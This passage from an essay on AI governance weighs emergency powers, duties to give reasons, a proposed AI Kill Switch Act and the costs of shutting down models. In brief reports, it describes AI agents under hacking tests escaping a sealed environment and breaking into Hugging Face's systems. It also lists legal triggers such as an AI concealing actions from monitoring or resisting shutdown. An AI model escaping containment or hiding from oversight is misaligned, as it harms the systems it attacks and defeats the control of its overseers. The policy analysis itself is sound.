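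Thomas Nagel, an American philosopher, would accept much of this. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he argues that a state owes a special justification to the people under its laws because it forces those laws on them in their name and expects them to accept and uphold them. A state also enforces its immigration rules against foreigners abroad, but it does not ask them to accept those rules, so it only has to show them that it does not violate their basic human rights. The same would apply to an export rule that stops a foreign hospital from using a chatbot.

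A. J. Julius objected in *Nagel's Atlas* (2006) that a tyrant could escape the duty to justify himself by never claiming to act in his subjects' name. Williams faces the same problem with the Helots, since the Spartans claimed no authority over them. He answered that slavery like the Helots' violates rights whether or not anyone claims authority, but this answer covers only severe wrongs.

Arash Abizadeh, a political theorist, thinks the duty to give reasons depends on coercion instead. In *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008), he argues that coercing people threatens their autonomy, so a state must justify its coercion to everyone it coerces. Border guards coerce foreigners as much as citizens, he says, so foreigners are entitled to take part in deciding how a state controls its borders. David Miller replied in *Why Immigration Controls Are Not Coercive* (2010) that forcing someone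 to do a particular thing is different from stopping her from doing one thing while leaving her many other options.

Even on Abizadeh's account, the hospital's claim is uncertain. Lutnick threatened to penalize Anthropic, not the hospital. The hospital lost a service because Lutnick coerced Anthropic, so its complaint is that the order affected it.

In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), Robert Goodin examines the common belief that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. He points out that we cannot know whom a decision will affect until somebody has made it. If Congress votes on whether to ban exports of an AI model, the ban will hurt Brazilians only if it passes. To avoid this circularity, he argues, we would have to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect, which means giving nearly everybody in the world a vote on nearly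 everything. Since that is impractical, he considers substitutes such as compensating outsiders for harm.

Writers on AI often appeal to this principle without following it that far. The Harvard Law Review's *Co-Governance and the Future of AI Regulation* (2025) argues that everyone should have a part in governing AI because everyone will feel its impact. But it concludes that regulation should move "closer to home", which leaves out people affected outside the United States, such as those at a hospital in Brazil.

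It is much easier to give reasons to everyone affected than to give them all votes. When a government publishes its reasons for Americans, Brazilians can read them too, so the huge number of people affected is not a good objection to giving them an explanation. The strongest argument for a narrow duty to give reasons is diplomatic, because a government negotiating with several countries may not want to tell all of them what it fears.

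International trade law already gives foreigners some right to reasons. In the 1990s the United States banned imports of shrimp from countries that did not protect sea turtles from fishing nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its Appellate Body accepted that the United States could protect turtles, but criticised the American procedure because it gave countries no formal chance to be heard and no written reasons for refusals. An AI export order might be exempt from this rule under trade law's exception for essential security interests, but the case shows that a government can explain its decisions to people who cannot vote for it.

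Foreigners inside the United States have a much stronger claim to a reason than foreigners abroad. A Canadian engineer on Anthropic's staff in San Francisco pays American taxes and must obey American law. The state owes her a reason on Nagel's view because it demands that she accept its laws, and on Abizadeh's view because it can coerce her. The June order put her in the same category as the hospital in Brazil. The government may have had a security reason for doing that, but if so, it owed her that reason.

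### Whether any reason could satisfy everyone

David Enoch argues in *Against Public Reason* (2015) that the search for reasons acceptable to everyone is hopeless. If one citizen thinks the state should never restrict software and another thinks building frontier AI is a sin, no AI policy is acceptable to both. A defender of Rawls can say that only reasonable citizens count, and define "reasonable" to exclude these two. But then the policy is acceptable only to imaginary people who already share most of the defender's views, and real dissenters have no reason to care what those people would accept.

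A related objection is that the principle defeats itself, because many intelligent people reject the idea that political rules must be acceptable to everyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders answer that the principle only limits the use of power and forces nothing on anyone. They also deny that public reason was meant to imitate actual consent, so they are not troubled when real people disagree with the result. This is a reasonable answer about the constitution, but it does little to explain to a company why it has lost its licence.

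Pamuk prefers a more modest requirement, which avoids most of Enoch's objection. Under it, officials must defend their decisions publicly in terms that people can understand and dispute, even if the reasons are partisan and many people reject them. A libertarian can understand the claim that a model helps attackers poison a water supply, and she can look for evidence that it is false. She could not dispute the order in this way if the official said only that he had prayed about the matter or did not trust the company. The requirement gives opponents something specific to challenge in court or at the next election, though it cannot guarantee that anyone will accept the order.

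The other main objection is that a clever official can find a good reason for anything, and people may not examine it closely. In a 1978 study by the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz, researchers asked people at a university photocopier if they could go first with five pages. When the researcher gave no reason, 60 percent agreed. When he said he was in a rush, 94 percent did. But 93 percent also agreed when he said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why he should go first. With twenty pages to copy, the empty reason made no difference and only the real one helped. People seem to check reasons more carefully when agreeing would inconvenience them more, so it matters that officials give their reasons to the people their decisions burden.

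Lazar replies that a good explanation covers which procedure an official followed, what evidence he used and whether he treated similar cases alike. Outsiders can check all of these without knowing what he privately thought. A polished reason can still be a pretext, but a pretext is easier to expose when there is a written claim to compare with the documents.

In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the US Supreme Court held that judges may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. An agency that acted on a weak reason therefore can't defend its order in court with a better one its lawyers thought of later.

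A stated reason also commits the official who gives it, as Frederick Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995). If an agency says it suspended a model for writing attacks on water pumps in response to a short prompt, it will have to suspend a rival company's model with the same fault or explain the difference. This tempts officials to write vaguely. South African law counters this by requiring "adequate" reasons, which leaves a judge to decide whether "security concerns" is enough.

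The duty to give reasons still slows officials down, because they need time to write the reasons well and check the evidence for them. An official who expects an attack tonight may have only one analyst's warning to go on.

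## Emergencies: whether urgent danger excuses a government from these tests

Suppose the analyst warns that attackers plan to shut down hospital computers in several cities tonight, using a newly released model. The official cannot check the warning by evening or tell the developer where it came from, and an ordinary regulation would take months. Patients may die if she waits and the analyst is right, but if she orders the model offline and he is wrong, the developer and its customers lose a few days' use of it.

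Urgent danger is the strongest case for fast, discretionary control, and frontier AI strengthens it. A developer can give millions of people a new capability on the day of a launch, so attackers may get it as soon as defenders do. AI agents, which take actions instead of only answering questions, work much faster than people. Legislators are slow, and Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-talking tree.

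In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly sealed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, used the intrusion to argue for emergency powers. In *AI is already too powerful*, Lieu (2026) wrote that the agents took tens of thousands of actions and shared with each other the weaknesses they found. He thought their lack of malice should worry people more, because someone could give the next model a malicious goal.

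Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was less alarmed. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that by most accounts the system had done what people directed it to do and had found software weaknesses along the way.

The timing also complicates Lieu's argument. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). During the attack, even an official with unlimited emergency powers would not have known which company to stop. The intrusion is good evidence that real systems are at risk, but much weaker evidence that a faster government would have protected the system that was attacked. Better monitoring inside OpenAI would probably have helped more.

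### Five views of emergency power

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke gave rulers a power, which he called prerogative, to act for the public good "without the prescription of the law, and sometimes even against it". In his example, an official may pull down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading, even though the law protects the house. Locke thought that legislatures were too large and slow to handle such cases and that nobody could foresee them all.

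Locke allows a ruler prerogative only for the people's benefit. If he abuses it, the people have no judge to turn to and may "appeal to Heaven", by which Locke meant revolt. The threat of revolt may deter a tyrant, but it doesn't help a company that has lost a model for a month. Locke also noticed that good rulers create a danger, because their successors cite their actions as precedent.

The German jurist Carl Schmitt opened *Political Theology* (1922) with the claim "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception." He argued that a constitution can name the person who acts in an emergency, but no rule can define in advance what counts as an emergency or what ending it will require. Whoever decides this therefore stands above the rules. On this view, Lutnick's June order against Anthropic's models showed who was sovereign over American AI, and the lawyers debating export regulations were focused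 on the wrong question.

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and defended Hitler's political murders the following year, but this does not refute his argument. A possible reply is that the decision he thought one person must make can be divided, as it is in South Africa's constitution. A state of emergency there ends after 21 days unless parliament extends it by majority vote, any further extension needs 60 percent, and courts can rule on whether the declaration was valid. Schmitt could answer that a president with the army behind him might ignore these limits, but having the power to do so would not give the president the right.

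The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend executive discretion without Schmitt's hostility to democracy. In *The Executive Unbound* (2010), they argue that legislatures and courts learn about a crisis late, know less than the executive, and usually grant it new powers or decline to interfere. They think politics restrains presidents better than law does. A president needs votes and cooperation, and if people suspect him of inventing threats, they will not support him against a real one. He therefore has reason to prove his good faith, perhaps by appointing officials from the other party or by letting outsiders see the evidence.

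The June order partly supports this view. Members of both parties had questioned it, and Lutnick lifted it after 18 days, before any court had ruled. But Anthropic had also made concessions by then, so political pressure may not be why he lifted it. Political checks also protect some people better than others. Anthropic has famous customers and friends in Congress, which a small developer might not have, and the foreigners who lost access could not vote.

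Dyzenhaus replies that law can govern emergencies if legislators, officials and judges all work at it. He wants legislatures to design special institutions in advance and judges to keep demanding reasons, and he thinks merely nominal review by a court is worse than none. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, the British Parliament let the Home Secretary detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. The House of Lords ruled against this power by eight votes to one in *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004). Most of the judges accepted that Britain faced an emergency, but they objected that British suspects who posed a similar threat remained free, so the government had not shown that it needed to detain only the foreigners.

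This supports Dyzenhaus, because the judges examined an emergency measure without taking over the fight against terrorism. But the ruling came three years after the attacks, and it did not free the detainees. British judges can declare a statute incompatible with human rights but cannot cancel it, so the detainees had to wait for Parliament to replace the law.

The legal scholar Oren Gross worries about what happens to law when officials stretch it to cover a crisis. In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), he proposes that an official may break the law if she believes that only an illegal act can prevent a catastrophe, provided that she openly admits it was illegal. The public then decides whether to ratify the act, for example through legislation or a jury's refusal to convict. If the public refuses, she may have to resign, pay compensation or go to prison. Abraham Lincoln did something similar in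 1861 when he expanded the army without Congress's approval. He told Congress that he had taken the measures "whether strictly legal or not" and trusted it to ratify them, which it largely did.

If Lutnick had followed Gross, he would have said in June that no law clearly allowed his order and asked Congress to judge it. That would have been more honest than relying on a rule about foreign military intelligence, and it would have set no precedent for stretching the export law. But few officials will risk prison by making such an admission, and a frightened majority may ratify almost anything that hurts only a minority.

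The idea is also harder to apply to AI companies because an official can pull down a house herself, but she usually needs the developer to switch off a model. If she admits that her order is illegal, the developer has no legal duty to obey it. It may still comply because it believes her warning, in which case the order is effectively a request, or because it fears what she will do next, in which case it is in the same position as the bank clerk.

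### Whether emergencies are foreseeable and whether they end

These writers disagree partly about what legislators can foresee. Locke and Schmitt are right that nobody can list every danger in advance, but legislators can decide who may break down a door in a fire without predicting the fire. Officials have only a few useful measures against a hosted AI model. They can have it slowed down, have one capability disabled, limit who uses it, or have it shut down. Legislators can describe these measures and decide who may order them, for how long and on what evidence, without knowing what the next model will be able to do.

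The other disagreement is about whether governments give emergency powers back. The worst case is the German decree that suspended civil liberties after the Reichstag fire of February 1933, which remained in force until 1945. In the United States, President Carter declared an emergency over the hostages in Iran in 1979, and his successors were still renewing it more than forty years later. Posner and Vermeule think people exaggerate the tendency to keep emergency powers, and some governments have given them up. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired two years later.

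The rules for renewal probably explain much of the difference, because an emergency power is more likely to end if it lapses when no one acts. A president can extend an American emergency with a yearly notice, and Congress normally needs his signature to end it. Britain's coronavirus powers had a fixed expiry date, so someone had to make the case for keeping them.

The power Lutnick claimed outlasted his order. Five days after the order, Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) observed that the government had shown it could and would stop a model from spreading, but that there was no clear answer about who should decide or on what evidence.

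An official may believe that an attack is hours away and have no statute to act under. She can first ask the developer to withdraw the model. If it refuses, Locke's argument may morally excuse her for ordering the withdrawal anyway, especially if she does no more than the danger requires, admits the doubt about her authority and goes to Congress at once. It does not give her legal authority, though, and the excuse gets weaker each time the same kind of emergency recurs, because it becomes easier to foresee. After several such emergencies, much of the blame would belong to Congress, since she cannot pass a law herself.

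### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the intrusion. The bill would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or suspend suspicious accounts. It covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

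The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, once she or he determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The bill defines this as any of the following outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million in damage;
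- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. Defying it could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations could cost up to $2 million a day, in each case after notice and a hearing. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, while the order stayed in force. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order.

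Legally, this is a clear improvement on the June letter. Elected legislators would have created the power for this purpose, the trigger would be public, and a court could review the order. Congress exempted export controls from the Administrative Procedure Act, but the bill does not exempt these orders, so judges could probably ask whether the Secretary had reasoned properly.

The bill handles timing less well. An order would have no expiry date, and the court would have no deadline to rule. The Secretary would have to report the order to Congress, again without a deadline, but would not have to give the company written reasons when issuing it. A company could therefore lose a model within hours and wait many months to get it back. The bill would also give companies 15 days to report an incident, which is oddly slow given that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days.

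The bill might not have applied to either of the summer's crises, though Lieu presents it as the answer to both. In June, researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards, but nobody had publicly reported an attack, so there was probably no covered incident. Lieu describes a power to act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk", but the bill's emergency power begins only after an incident has occurred.

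Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) raised a similar doubt about the Hugging Face breach, because it began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The test arguably ended when the agents escaped, but an unreleased model would still have no customers or revenue. Read literally, the revenue rule might exempt any new model in its first year, when its dangers are least understood. The Secretary could correct this by updating the definitions of covered companies and systems, but the bill gives no similar power to change the definition of an incident.

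The posted text is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. Its drafters foresaw that an AI system might escape control, but apparently not that it might do so from inside a test. Legislators can expect to foresee dangers only partly, which is a reason to let an agency update the definitions under supervision and to keep the power itself narrow.

Parts of the definition are also very broad. A hospital's scheduling assistant that ignored an instruction might count as pursuing an unintended goal in a "high-stakes context". Proportionality should prevent a shutdown over that, but only if someone enforces it. Thierer thinks officials are "far more likely" to misuse such a power than to stop an intrusion with it. He also expects companies to treat the government's requirements as a ceiling and stop competing on safety. An expiry date and written reasons could largely address his worry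 about misuse, but nobody yet has evidence on how developers would respond.

On 26 November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats on 3 January 2027. If Congress does not, he will have to introduce it again, but by then he will chair the Democratic caucus in a House that his party controls.

### Graded remedies and the developers' proposals

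Rasser, whose proposal for an independent AI agency would require published findings within a month, wants officials to have choices between doing nothing and switching a model off. Rasser matches the remedy to the problem:

- For a narrow way around a model's safeguards, the developer patches and monitors it.
- For moderate help to people who misuse the model, the developer keeps offering it on conditions, to fewer users and with better logging.
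- For a high-risk capability with safeguards people can get around, officials restrict access temporarily while the developer fixes it.
- For an acute threat to national security, officials issue an emergency order and begin a classified review.

With the list, both sides in the June dispute would have known what they needed to prove. It would not have settled the dispute, because Anthropic saw the weakness as narrow and the government saw it as acute. Rasser therefore treats a body to evaluate dangers and the authority to act on them as separate needs. Officials without that authority resort to unsuitable laws even when they have an evaluator, and if they have only the authority, they rely on whichever chief executive has access to a cabinet secretary.

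His 72-hour review depends on the agency having tested the model before release, so that it only has to check one new claim. The existing federal testing centre has done more than 40 evaluations, but it has roughly 30 staff, and an unexpected weakness may be something they never tested. His agency would also issue its temporary order only after the 72 hours, which is too late to stop an attack tonight.

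AI developers have also asked for binding rules, though they disagree about how much power the government should get. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's June proposal included an outside evaluator that could not block a release. On 9 September, after several of its agents had misbehaved, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national rules. Its requests included testing standards, independent assessments and incident reporting, according to the Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, adds "pre-deployment evaluation gates". The word "gates" suggests that a model that fails evaluation could be kept from release, but the press reports do not say who would decide.

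Anthropic went further in June, when Amodei called for a government blocking power like aviation regulators' power to ground an aircraft. The framework that Anthropic (2026) published with his essay sets out options for preventing abuse of that power. Under one option, the agency would have to sue for a remedy instead of imposing it. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the agency could act provisionally, but the measure would end after a set period unless a court upheld it. Under Lieu's bill, by contrast, an order continues if nobody answers the company's appeal.

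Anthropic would be subject to this power and was in court against the Pentagon when it published the framework, so it had an interest in strong safeguards. One safeguard may go too far, because the agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment of a danger. This would make it harder for an official to invent a threat. But if the evaluators had missed a real threat, the agency might have to wait, even during an attack, until one of them changed their report.

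### An illustrative order with a clock

The following order is an illustration and not part of any bill. Suppose Congress has passed a statute that lets the head of an independent agency act against a model when there is credible evidence that it will soon help cause severe harm. On Monday at noon, she receives the analyst's warning about the hospitals. The statute sets this timetable:

| Time | What officials must do | What the order then satisfies |
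|---|---|---|
| Hour 0 | Send a signed order that cites the statute, states the danger in general terms and uses the narrowest measure likely to work; announce that the order exists | A mandate to rule and legality |
| Day 3 | Give the company written reasons, publish a summary and brief a congressional committee | Part of public justification; accountability begins |
| Day 14 | Prove the danger at a hearing before a judge who can narrow or cancel the order | Reviewability; proper purpose, if the evidence supports the stated reason |
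| Day 30 | Let the order expire, or persuade the judge to renew it on up-to-date evidence | Reviewability continues; accountability, once the committee has questioned the officials |

The order takes effect immediately, and it meets the first two tests at noon on Monday only because Congress had already acted. For the next three days, the company must obey an official whose reasons it cannot examine, and nobody could tell if she were acting out of spite. That is a real drawback of acting quickly, but she cannot extend the three days on her own.

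By Thursday the company can compare her reasons with its own records. If she has confused two versions of its model, its engineers can tell her, and she can withdraw the order before the hearing. The hospitals and other developers can learn from the summary what kind of danger she had in mind, and the full reasons can follow once it is safe to publish them. At the hearing she has to prove her case, which is fairer than making the company prove that an attack will not happen. The June shutdown would have reached this stage four days before it ended.

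The timetable would not limit the official if she could issue the same order again on day 31, so the statute would have to forbid a new order based on the old evidence. Posner and Vermeule would still expect the judge to approve nearly every renewal. Some judges would, but a judge who has to rule on written reasons, with the company's engineers present, will find the weakest orders harder to approve.

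### What each mistake would cost

If the government wrongly delays acting and the attack happens, the harm can be irreversible, as when patients die because a hospital lost its records. A wrong shutdown usually does less damage per day, but the damage adds up and spreads beyond the developer. Customers lose the products they built on the model, and defenders lose a tool for finding weaknesses in their own systems. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the June order did not improve safety at all. Rasser adds that unpredictable shutdowns push foreign customers towards Chinese models, which may be cheaper and nearly as capable.

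A weak warning can justify a short shutdown order without justifying a long one. Suppose a shutdown costs $20 million a day, the attack would cost $2 billion, the warning has a 10 percent chance of being right, and engineers need three days to check it. Waiting has an expected cost of $200 million, while a three-day shutdown costs $60 million, so the official should act even though the warning is probably wrong. If nobody checks the warning and the shutdown lasts 30 days, it costs $600 million, three times the expected harm from the attack.

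The answer changes if attackers can use another model. If there is an 80 percent chance that they would switch to a rival's model, the shutdown prevents only $40 million of expected harm, which is less than even three days of shutdown would cost. That is why it mattered in June whether other models could find the same flaws. Disabling one feature might still be worthwhile if it stopped the attack as reliably as a full shutdown, because it would cost only $2 million a day, or $6 million for three days.

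A real official would not know these figures, and fear of blame would give her a reason to exaggerate the danger. Congress could counter this by compensating companies for orders that turn out to be unfounded. Under American law, owners often get no compensation for property destroyed in an emergency. In *United States v. Caltex* (1952), the Supreme Court held that the government did not have to pay for oil depots the army had blown up in Manila to keep them from the Japanese. Compensation would make an agency weigh costs that otherwise fall on the company and perhaps its customers, but it might also make the official hesitate when the danger is real.
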